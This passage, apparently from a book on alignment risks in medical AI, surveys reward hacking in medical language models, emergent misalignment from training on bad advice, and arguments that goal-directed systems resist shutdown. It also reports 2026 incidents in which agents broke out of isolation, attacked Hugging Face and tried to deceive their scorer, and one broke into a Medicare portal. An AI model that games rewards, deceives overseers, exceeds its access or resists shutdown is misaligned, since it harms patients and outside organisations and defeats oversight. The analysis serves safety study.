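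Doctor-R1's reward covers bedside manner as well as medicine. After each turn, a judge model scores the reply from −5 to 5 on eight qualities, and the reward is the weighted average divided by 5. Lai and colleagues found that early in training the model repeated expressions of empathy that contained little information. The table uses their final weights with invented scores for two replies.

| Quality | Weight | Soothing reply | Useful question |
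|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 | 5 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 1.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Medical accuracy | 1.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gathering information | 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement with an expert's reply | 0.7 | 0 | 4 |
| Completeness | 0.7 | 0 | 3 |
| Empathy | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Humility | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.74** |

With these weights, the useful question scores higher. The team also added a veto that sets the whole reward to −1 if the safety score is negative, and to −0.75 if the reasoning or accuracy score is negative. The veto seems to have made the model safer. With it, 0.8% of replies had a negative safety score, compared with 1.8% without it.

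But a veto can also favour saying very little. If the useful question has more than about a 24% chance of a safety veto, the soothing reply gets a higher reward on average. Whether this happens depends on how the judge treats omissions. In one example from Lai and colleagues, the judge vetoed a sensible question because the model hadn't first asked which medicines the patient was taking. A judge that strict might veto the soothing reply too.

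The judge is therefore the weak point. It was a copy of the small general model the team was training, and on 40 test cases its rankings correlated only weakly (about 0.24) with those of two physicians. This leaves the model in training many ways to raise its score without doing anything a doctor would value. People caught the repeated sympathy by reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day during training, and they reported that the problem had gone by the later reviews.

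QuarkMedSearch's problem came from a reward for formatting. The agent earned points for a correct answer and, separately, fewer points for an answer in the required format. During training, its format score rose steadily while its accuracy fluctuated without improving. The agent had learned to produce an answer, right or wrong, before it ran out of room for more searching.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a correct format earns 0.2. On a hard question, the agent can keep searching, with a 30% chance of finding the answer in time and a 70% chance of running out of room and producing nothing. Or it can guess early and be right 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

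| | Keep searching | Guess early |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.40 |
| Repaired reward | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

Under the repaired reward, a correct answer scores 1 in the right format and 0.8 in the wrong one, and a wrong answer scores 0. Accuracy and format then improved together. However, an agent that has found no answer still loses nothing by guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. This may be acceptable for a search puzzle with a single hidden answer, but a doctor who asks about a drug interaction would much rather be told that the search failed than be given a guess.

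These are real cases of reward hacking in medical AI, and none of them required a general agent with open-ended goals. In each, the developers found the problem during training and changed the reward. None of the three papers reports reward hacking in a product that patients were using, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Users see only the replies, and without seeing the reward, an outsider couldn't tell a padded list of diagnoses or a kind but empty message from an ordinary poor answer.

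### Bad medical advice and unrelated questions

The general construction of these models also allows a failure that doesn't involve exploiting a reward. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad medical advice has the same effect. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, telling someone never to see a doctor, for example, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each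 set of answers. They did the same for seven other subjects, including law, personal finance and car maintenance.

The researchers measured misalignment by asking each model 44 questions and counting the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Answers that were merely mistaken didn't count. Training on any of the sets of wrong advice produced substantial misalignment, and subtle errors produced slightly more than obvious ones. The copies trained on correct advice didn't show this change, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

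Ten of the 44 questions were about health, so the model trained on bad medical advice was tested partly on a subject related to its training. The rest covered topics such as political beliefs, boredom and what the model would do as ruler of the world.

The effect doesn't depend on copying bad answers word for word. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate advice. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, yet misalignment appeared in many of the subject areas.

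#### Why it spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute this to patterns for many kinds of character that the model learned in pretraining. Training could make 6,000 wrong medical answers more likely by adjusting the model's knowledge of each disease separately. It could also make them all more likely at once by strengthening the pattern for a character who gives harmful advice. Such a character would give harmful advice about money and politics too. The training data fit both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful", much as the X-rays in an earlier example fit both "detect pneumonia" and "detect the scanner".

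The evidence for this is unusually direct. The team used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One of them, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. Some of the reasoning models also wrote that they had a "bad boy persona".

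These experiments show that the feature controls the behaviour, but they don't fully explain why training strengthens it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) offer a partly different account, in which training wears away the good behaviour that developers had added earlier. They found that the models best aligned at the start deteriorated more, even after controlling for model size, but they caution that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The two accounts are compatible, since a harmful character might emerge most clearly where earlier training had suppressed it most.

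#### How often it happens

The rate of misaligned answers varies widely with the model, the data and the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical training, compared with 0% to 9% for a model with 8 billion. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments with medical data, larger models were also much more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment.

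Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code. It appeared late in training, so stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of the trained skill. With medical data, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases, but the misalignment was harder to separate from the task itself. This makes sense because bad medical advice can harm someone more directly than a program with a security flaw can.

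Earlier training seems to offer little protection against harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different pretraining, some of which behaved much better than others before fine-tuning. All four became misaligned, whether they were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or encouragement of extreme sports.

Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data may help more. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was bad advice and half was normal chat. Two small models trained on the medical version showed negligible misalignment, though one of them still reached a misalignment rate of 18% when trained on bad financial advice. The chat data probably explain part of the medical result, but the models had 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues had found low rates at that size anyway.

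The choice of training examples also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied car, career and education advice rather than medical advice. A model trained on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on only 5% of that set, about 295 examples, gave rates from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples the team picked. These smaller sets contained only bad advice, so a training set that is 5% bad advice might not have the same effect.

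#### Could it happen to a real medical product?

No company would knowingly train a medical model on thousands of wrong answers, so the experiments are better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely. Wang and colleagues' other results are fairly reassuring. When the training data mixed right and wrong advice, the outcome depended on the share that was wrong. Ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model was slightly misaligned before training or slightly incoherent afterwards. About 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code.

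A flawed reward is a more plausible source of misalignment than a flawed textbook, because developers can create one without noticing. When Wang and colleagues trained models that hacked their rewards on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. It isn't known whether padding a list of diagnoses or repeating sympathetic phrases has similar side effects. The three medical teams tested their finished models on medical and search tasks, which wouldn't reveal them.

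### Why an image classifier can't fail in this way

Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia classifier on X-rays with every label reversed. It will classify healthy lungs as diseased and diseased lungs as healthy, which is dangerous. But it can't give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, because it accepts only an image and returns only a probability between 0 and 1.

A network trained on labelled X-rays also has different internal patterns. It learns features for edges, ribs and scanner markings, but no collection of human characters that bad labels could strengthen. The nearest equivalent is the result by Cooke and colleagues, in which adding one abnormality to an X-ray changed a model's scores for others, though the error spread only to findings on the model's own list.

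The classifier has this protection because of how it is built, not because it is used in medicine. A multimodal model that answers written questions about X-rays is a language model with an image input, so it could in principle develop both a classifier's shortcuts and a chatbot's emergent misalignment.

### When a clinical assistant can act

A poor answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it, but a model that can place orders itself can cause harm without that step. The diagnostic model of Hua and colleagues, for example, lists diagnoses and requests tests, and it earns a bonus of 0.1 if the tests could tell those diagnoses apart. It loses the bonus if it requests invented tests or tests from other departments, but the reward does not penalize it for requesting more tests.

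In one example, a man with a history of liver cancer had a mass in the floor of his mouth, and the tissue contained bile, which strongly suggested that the cancer had spread. The model ranked liver cancer first but listed 14 named antibody tests, two stains and an analysis of five genes to be done. The long list was harmless in training, because another language model made up the results. A hospital would have to pay for those tests, and a needle biopsy might not provide enough tissue for all of them. The flaw in the reward hardly matters if a pathologist reads the list and crosses most of it out, but it costs money and may delay the diagnosis if the list goes straight to the laboratory.

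Developers are moving towards systems that do more than answer questions. QuarkMedSearch can run searches and open web pages, making up to 128 tool calls per question, and one of its published answers took 29. Lin and colleagues also added QuarkMedSearch's training data to a model that writes long medical reports for Alibaba's own business. Medical experts preferred the new reports in 48.9% of comparisons and the old ones in 27.7%. Other researchers have built simulated hospital record systems for testing agents, such as MedAgentBench in 2025. These systems are still well short of independent practice. QuarkMedSearch reads web pages but doesn't place medical orders, and Lai and colleagues describe Doctor-R1 as a research prototype that nobody should use for medical advice.

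The table shows how an assistant's narrowness changes as a hospital gives it more to do. The jobs are hypothetical, and the same underlying model could do all of them.

| Job | One task? | Few possible actions? | Short horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft discharge letters for a doctor to sign | In use only | Yes. It produces a draft. | Yes. One letter. |
| Answer whatever patients type | No | It only writes, but patients may act on what it writes. | One conversation |
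| Search a patient's records to answer a doctor's question | In use only | Yes, if it can read the records but not change them. | Dozens of steps, one answer |
| Renew prescriptions from a fixed list at the existing dose | Yes, if separate software blocks everything else | Yes. It renews or refers to a doctor. | Each decision is short, but they repeat for years. |
| Order tests and adjust drugs between appointments | No | No | No |

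An assistant that accepts free text is not limited to one task unless separate software restricts its answers. Most medical chatbots lack such restrictions from their first day of use. The underlying model is general, so a patient who asks a discharge assistant about money or suicide will usually get a reply from the same model that writes the discharge letters.

An assistant's set of possible actions stops being small when its words take effect without anyone approving them. The number of tools is a poor guide to the size of that set. QuarkMedSearch has only three kinds of action (search, open a page and answer), but it can search for any text. Its searches are still less dangerous than a single tool that sends free-text drug orders to the pharmacy. The prescription assistant in the table has authority over treatment, but it has fewer possible actions than a chatbot with no authority.

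A system no longer has a short horizon once one of its decisions affects the information it uses for the next, even if every conversation lasts only a minute. Suppose an assistant writes "pain probably due to anxiety" in a patient's record and reads that note before the patient's next visit. It is then more likely to reach and record the same conclusion again. As with the small errors in insulin dosing, each step may look reasonable while the patient's treatment gets further from the right one. Doctor-R1 already has a memory of this kind across patients. It stores exchanges that earned high rewards and consults two of them before each new reply. Physicians who reviewed a sample of these exchanges found 84% helpful and none harmful, but the same judge model that had once rewarded empty sympathy also determines which exchanges are kept.

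## What open-ended goals add

Most failures of the medical systems described so far came from a flawed proxy or flawed data. None of those systems gathered resources or resisted shutdown, the behaviours central to the strict definition of misalignment. The usual argument that AI would behave this way concerns agents with *open-ended goals*, which have no natural stopping point and no fixed limit on the means of achieving them. The people who developed it had far more capable machines in mind than medical devices, but its premises are specific enough to check against one.

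### Why a chess robot might resist shutdown

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, made the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so if it picks its actions by how well they serve that goal, it will act to prevent shutdown. It will also acquire computers and energy, because these would help it play better chess. Omohundro expected the same of almost any sufficiently powerful system, whatever its goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) restates his argument about self-protection.

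The short version leaves several premises unstated. Written out, they are roughly these:

1. The system chooses actions by predicting which will best achieve its goal.
2. The goal concerns the future, beyond the moment when someone might switch the system off.
3. Shutdown would make success less likely.
4. The system's predictions cover shutdown, so it can compare a future in which it is running with one in which it is off.
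5. At least one available action makes shutdown less likely, and costs less than it gains.

If all five hold, the system will take such an action unless it has something better to do.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012) states the second premise explicitly in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he argues that self-preservation is useful to an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. He also ties the fourth premise to ability, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because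 an agent needn't feel any urge to do these things, just as people fill out tax returns to avoid trouble without having a drive to do so.

An ordinary chess program shows how much the argument depends on the last two premises. The program looks for the moves most likely to win, and a shutdown would stop it from winning. But its predictions cover only the board and its only actions are legal moves, so its search never includes ways to prevent a shutdown. A stronger version would search further ahead, but still only through chess positions. Omohundro's robot has the same goal, but he imagines it modelling itself and acting in the physical world.

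### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It uses the same framework as the sepsis policies, with states, actions and a rule for what follows each action. An *optimal* policy earns the highest reward possible in its environment. The paper examines what optimal policies have in common across many different rewards.

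Suppose a system can either stop or continue. Stopping leads to shutdown, a final state where the system stays forever. Continuing lets it choose any of three other final states. Each final state has a fixed reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which the system receives at every step it spends there. Only long-run reward matters. Each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, so there is a three in four chance that the system has to continue to reach the best one. If continuing gave it a choice of a thousand final states, the chance would be 99.9%.

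The horizon changes this result. Let the rewards be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the junction paying a reward $w$ from the same distribution, and let later rewards count for less by the usual factor $\gamma$. Stopping pays $r_0$ at every step. Continuing pays $w$ once and then $M$, the best of the three remaining rewards, at every later step. After multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$, continuing is better when

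$$r_0<(1-\gamma)\,w+\gamma M$$

Because $r_0$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of this equals the average of the right-hand side. The average of $w$ is 1/2 and the average of $M$ is 3/4, so the chance is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{3\gamma}{4}=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{4}$$

A system that counts only the next reward is equally likely to do better by stopping or by continuing. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$, the chance that continuing is better rises to 62.5%, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it rises to almost 75%.

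Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average reward per step that an optimal system could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In this example, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the junction has 3/4, so "Continue" leads to more power. It is also the better choice for most reward functions.

The theorem holds without assuming random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and another state gets it in the other 18. The general proof uses the same kind of counting. If the long-run outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many arrangements of any reward favour the first action as the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened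 the guarantee for a toy example of this kind, from at least half of the arrangements to at least three-quarters.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping its rules but ignoring its score. Immediate death leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open, so most rewards favour staying alive. They conclude that agents maximising their average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, "if physically possible".

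That condition matters a great deal for medical devices. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite environments, not the policies that training produces. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. But training can select only for what happens during training. If nobody ever switches the system off in the simulator, a policy that would resist shutdown can earn exactly the same reward as one that wouldn't.

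"Most rewards" also means most arrangements of reward, each counted once, whereas engineers choose a reward for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a good reward may still be hard to write. They also say they don't yet understand when a policy that seeks power would take power from others. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent can stay alive without taking power from any person.

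### The argument applied to an insulin pump

An insulin pump meets some of the five premises but fails the ones that would lead to resistance.

| Premise | Does it hold for an insulin pump? |
|---|---|
| It chooses actions by prediction. | Sometimes. Model predictive control does this, but a learned policy may turn readings straight into doses. |
| Its goal concerns the future. | Briefly. Commercial controllers that predict usually look 30 to 60 minutes ahead. |
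| Shutdown makes success less likely. | Yes. Without insulin, glucose rises. |
| Its predictions cover shutdown. | No. They cover glucose, insulin and food. |
| An action makes shutdown less likely. | Not by design. Its only action is a dose. |

The insulin pump's inputs are glucose readings, past doses and perhaps meals, so it can't represent the person who might switch it off. It also has no action aimed at that person. Its doses do affect the wearer, who could be unable to remove the pump after a severe overdose. But to use an overdose to prevent removal, a policy would have to connect the dose with the wearer's loss of consciousness and the pump's continued operation. The inputs contain no information about either of those outcomes. More computing power would improve the pump's glucose predictions without adding that information.

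In the simulator that Fox and colleagues used, the episode ended early only when the virtual patient's glucose became extreme. Avoiding "shutdown" there meant keeping the patient alive, which is what doctors want. Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions would favour this, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one will. Fox and colleagues' first reward function was an exception, because it could score a fatal overdose higher than keeping the patient alive.

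A pump can be dangerous without resisting shutdown. Laidlaw and colleagues' cost-saving controller harmed its virtual patients through ordinary doses. The pump's design does rule out one way for the harm to continue. A patient or nurse who notices that something is wrong can take the pump off, and the pump will have done nothing to prevent it.

### Is a bounded goal enough?

The pump's modest goal may not fully explain this. A pump only has to keep one number in a range, whereas the agents in the argument seem to maximize something. But *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) argues that a modest goal gives much less protection than it appears to. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to align very capable AI.

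His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Extra water earns nothing once the cauldron is full, but a planner is never completely certain that it is. The broom maximises its *expected* score, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full. Even if it puts that probability at 99.9%, it keeps fetching water, because there might be a leak and another bucket would raise the probability a little.

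Bostrom makes the same point with an agent that has to produce exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can count them repeatedly and acquire more resources for further counting, provided the extra checks don't sacrifice anything that matters to the agent.

An obvious fix is to penalize each action. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 points, and each precaution halves the broom's estimated chance of failure. The first precaution raises the estimated chance of success from 99.9% to 99.95%, a gain of 0.0005. The second gains 0.00025 and the third 0.000125. The fourth would gain only about 0.00006, less than the penalty, so the broom stops after three.

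The penalty stops the broom from taking endless small precautions, but it doesn't stop a single drastic one. Suppose the broom is most likely to fail because Mickey empties the cauldron, and locking him out of the room would remove 90% of the doubt. Locking him out gains 0.0009 for the same penalty of 0.0001, so the broom does it first. All these numbers are invented. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalize locking people out and every other drastic action they would object to.

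#### The suspend button

Switching the broom off raises a related problem. Suppose its expected score is 0.999 if it keeps working, and the designers add a suspend button with a separate score for stopping when someone presses it. The broom does better by keeping people away from the button if stopping scores 0, and by pressing the button itself if stopping scores 1. If stopping scores exactly 0.999, it gains nothing by doing either. But Soares points out that an indifferent system also has no reason to keep the button working, and would not resist a software update that deleted it. He reported in 2017 that researchers had found no method that solved all these problems at once.

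An insulin pump escapes the dilemma because its off switch plays no part in its calculations and it can't rewrite its own software.

#### Limited optimisation and separate services

One response to the cauldron problem is to limit how hard the system optimises. Soares lists three research problems of this kind: *mild optimization*, or not trying too hard; *conservatism*, or avoiding strange strategies; and *impact measures*, which discourage large side effects. Although easy to describe, all three are hard to define in a program. For instance, a broom told to accept the first plan with at least a 99% chance of success would stop looking for improvements, but it would still lock Mickey out if the first such plan involved doing so.

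Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to an earlier step. He notes that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and that more intelligence wouldn't give it one. Acquiring resources for the future would only waste effort, and training that penalises waste can suppress irrelevant planning as well as irrelevant actions. Drexler also uses one of Bostrom's own claims against the general argument. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then high intelligence can go with goals limited in scope and duration.

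Drexler proposes building broad abilities out of many separate services. One program might ask users what they need, another might supply a suitable tool, and others might check its work or develop its replacement. Each would have a task that ends. He thinks the programs can still have broad knowledge. Knowledge of chemistry and history improves a translation program, which still takes in text and returns text.

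Drexler and Soares disagree less than it seems. Drexler accepts the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's observation that a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, could lead a system to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The translator is safe partly because it returns one piece of text and stops. The broom's goal is just as finite, but nothing limits how long the broom can keep changing the room. A bounded goal therefore reliably protects against such extreme plans only when the system's actions and time are bounded too.

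The X-ray reader resembles Drexler's translator in that it takes in an image and returns a number. A hospital agent told to get a blood result into the record by noon is more like the broom. It might order a second sample in case the laboratory loses the first, and the patient would need another needle stick just to make the result slightly more likely to arrive on time.

### A drug designer with a fifty-year goal

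A thought experiment from 2014 is meant to show that a system could be deadly without being general. In it, a program that only designs medicines has the goal of reducing human deaths in 50 years' time. Its knowledge covers biology and epidemiology, and its drugs must pass a regulator's tests, which last a few years. The program designs a drug that helps patients throughout the tests but causes sterility or death much later, and whose effects spread to people who never took it. This meets the goal, because few people are left to die after 50 years.

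Whether shrinking the population achieves the goal depends on how the goal is worded. If 1% of 10 billion people die in the target year, that is 100 million deaths. If only 100 million people are alive, the same death rate gives 1 million deaths, a reduction of 99%. If the designers had asked for a lower death rate, shrinking the population wouldn't help by itself, although the rate could still fall if the old and the sick had all died earlier.

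It seems that a program could have this goal without general intelligence. One objection is that the concept of mortality is too complicated, since doctors know that the line between life and death isn't sharp, and an instruction to leave everything "important" unchanged would be even harder to interpret. But a drug designer could use a crude test, such as whether the heart has stopped. The care-management score had no concept of need or poverty, and it still ranked patients in a way that harmed the poorly served.

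Others object that a person would read the plan before anyone made the drug, and that a narrow program couldn't lie about it. But accurate output might still mislead that person. If the program returned a molecule and an estimate of deaths in 50 years, the estimate would be low and accurate, but the reader couldn't tell from it why there would be so few deaths.

One weakness of the scenario is that, to find this drug, the program would have to predict how a molecule affects births, epidemics and population size over half a century, which takes a model of much more than drug design. It couldn't learn that model by trial and error, because nobody can wait 50 years for each reward. The program works on a narrow subject, but its time horizon is as long and its actions are as far-reaching as those of the agents in Bostrom's argument.

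A milder version of the problem requires none of this. Suppose a company trains a program to design drugs that do well in three-year trials. A drug that damages the heart in the tenth year scores as well as one that doesn't, so training doesn't discourage the program from designing it. This is a proxy gap like the ones in earlier sections, and it could hurt many people even if the program has no plan to harm anyone.

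### Tools and agents

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, distinguishes bounded tools from autonomous systems, and the distinction fits many of these cases. He argues that no fixed statement of human values can keep a highly capable system aligned, partly because the system's own work changes what the words mean. For example, an assistant trained to obtain "consent" might build so much trust that users approve things they would otherwise refuse. But he accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for tools that are "bounded, task-specific, externally monitored". The danger comes from autonomous systems whose abilities outgrow the objective and whose actions change the world it described.

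"Often" is the right word for medicine. The care-management score was bounded and task-specific, and doctors reviewed some of its choices, yet its fixed target was wrong from the start. Some tools also change the conditions their objectives describe. The BEACON alarm changed how often clinicians ordered tests, and the hypothetical radiotherapy score changed who survived. Classifying a system as a tool or an agent therefore helps predict how it can fail and how far the failure can spread, but doesn't establish whether it is safe.

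### What two groups of investigators found in 2026

For most of its history, the argument about instrumental goals was based on hypothetical machines. By 2025, researchers were testing real models. Spizzirri reports that Lynch and colleagues found that year that models able to act as agents pursued misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations had indicated. In 2026, agents broke into the computers of outside organisations.

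In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

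METR concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to understand the program that scored them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's earlier account that they had done so to steal solutions to the test. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the required proof without doing the task, but they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer because they believed it would also examine the record of their work and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

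Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that some agents joined the attack for other reasons, such as finding particular solutions or obtaining shared login details, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

This fits the argument about instrumental goals in one important respect. Each agent had a bounded goal, to pass one task, but many of them pursued it by gathering information, access and collaborators far beyond the task. The agents were only partly like the broom, because they expected to fail, while the broom was almost sure of success. But like the broom, they kept acting after they had done enough, without knowing that they had.

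Self-preservation fits this pattern less well. Greenblatt describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked, the opposite of what a simple reading of Omohundro would predict. Bostrom allowed for this, noting that software that can exist in many copies may have little reason to preserve any particular one. Behaviour also varied between agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mentions one that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

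The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. It comes largely from their written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced them, and METR had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts with AI tools it calls "often-unreliable". The agents were also taking a test of hacking, so breaking into a computer was closer to their assigned work than it would be for a medical assistant.

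*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes an earlier incident that began with a much more innocent task, when someone asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

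Information Age's timeline gives the agent's task but not its reasoning, so any explanation of its motive is an inference. The simplest explanation is that the agent was trying to get data for its research and treated the refusal as an obstacle. It apparently kept no access for later use, which is weak evidence against a wider aim of gaining power. The Australian public learned of the breach only in September, and Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response.

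The care-management score also dealt with medical spending, but if the insurance claims it used had lacked important data, it would only have been less accurate. The agent could look for the missing data, and nobody had told it to break into anything.

In both incidents, agents took harmful steps that nobody had asked for, apparently to finish ordinary assignments. Neither incident shows an agent seeking power for its own sake or resisting being switched off, but the harmful steps are enough to make the instrumental argument relevant to any hospital that gives an agent broad access to its computers, even if the agent's task is only to write a report.

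### Four differences of degree

Four properties explain most of the difference between these agents and an insulin pump. Each varies by degree, and a developer can change one without changing the others.

| System | Action space | Horizon | Knowledge of its overseers | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | One score per image | A single image | None | Usually none |
| Insulin pump on sale | Doses of one drug | About an hour per plan | None | It may adjust a few settings. |
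| Medical chatbot | Any text | Usually one conversation | Broad knowledge of people, from pretraining | None, unless it keeps a memory |
| The agents that attacked Hugging Face | Almost anything a computer could do for them | Hours to days | Beliefs about the scorer, some of them wrong | Notes shared among hundreds of agents |

The action space determines which harms a system can cause directly and whether it can reach its own off switch. A longer horizon makes preparation worthwhile, as in the formula above, where the advantage of staying in operation grew with $\gamma$. However, the insulin simulations suggest that the number of decisions can matter more than the hours they cover.

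A system with knowledge of its overseers can behave differently when someone is checking, which an X-ray reader can't do. The Hugging Face agents had read a paper about their test and planned around a check that didn't exist, so even inaccurate knowledge can influence what a system does.

Learning after release lets a system find strategies that its developers never saw in testing. Challen and colleagues' imagined heparin pump was dangerous partly because it kept learning at the bedside. Freezing a model's parameters prevents that kind of learning, but an agent that can read and write notes can still learn while it works.

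The properties can also substitute for one another. Suppose a manufacturer adds a messaging feature to an insulin pump and rewards it for the number of hours that people keep the pump on. After a low reading, the feature sends one of ten fixed messages. In this invented example, 20% of wearers take the pump off for the day if the message advises a finger-prick test, but only 10% do if it says that everything is fine. A program that keeps learning after release will come to send the reassuring message more often, and so avoid shutdown while putting patients at risk. It needs no plan or model of the wearer, because it learns by trial and error on thousands of people what Omohundro's robot works out by foresight.

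## Dose limits, fixed software, trials and human review

The manufacturer of that imagined insulin pump could stop it from learning to send false reassurance in four ways. It could make the "everything is fine" message unavailable after a low reading, freeze the software before release, run a trial that counts severe lows instead of hours of wear, or have a nurse read the messages. Medicine already uses all four kinds of safeguard, mostly for reasons unrelated to alignment, and each protects against different failures.

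### Hard limits and penalties

A hard limit takes an action away from the system. If a program chooses among fixed dose levels, engineers can delete the forbidden ones before it chooses. A penalty leaves them available and subtracts $P$ points from the value of each. With $Q(s,a)$ as the estimated value of dose $a$ for a patient in state $s$, the program will still choose a forbidden dose whenever

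$$Q(s,a_{\text{forbidden}})-P>Q(s,a_{\text{allowed}})$$

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against encoding hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an optimised system can still violate an exclusion if other rewards outweigh the penalty.

Suppose survival earns 100 points, death loses 100, and the penalty for a forbidden dose is 30, as in the retrained AI Clinician. The program estimates that 60% of patients survive on the best allowed dose and 80% on a forbidden one. The allowed dose scores 60 − 40 = 20 points and the forbidden one scores 80 − 20 − 30 = 30, so the program picks the forbidden dose. If the 80% comes from records in which only healthier patients received that dose, the true survival rate might be 40%. The penalty gives no protection here because the program weighs it against the faulty estimate, whereas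 a hard limit would block the forbidden dose regardless of the estimate.

In this example, a penalty above 200 may not be enough. No treatment can improve a patient's result by more than 200 points, but a program's estimates can exceed what is possible, as they did when Gottesman and colleagues simulated their sepsis policy.

Other methods limit how often a policy breaks a rule on average. Zhao notes that this may not be enough when a violation is rare but severe. For example, an insulin pump that doses every five minutes gives 10,000 doses in about 35 days, so a limit of one massive overdose per 10,000 doses would allow each patient an overdose about every five weeks.

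Hard limits don't prevent errors inside the permitted range. A maximum insulin dose doesn't prevent underdosing, and a fixed minimum would be dangerous whenever glucose was already low. The limit therefore has to depend on the patient's condition, and someone has to know where to set it. A hard limit can also block the right treatment for an unusual patient, so a doctor needs a way to override it.

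Limiting the kind of action a system can take can be more effective than limiting the size of the action. The 2016 heparin policy kept its rate fixed between tests, so it couldn't give pulses, and nobody had to foresee that trick to prevent it.

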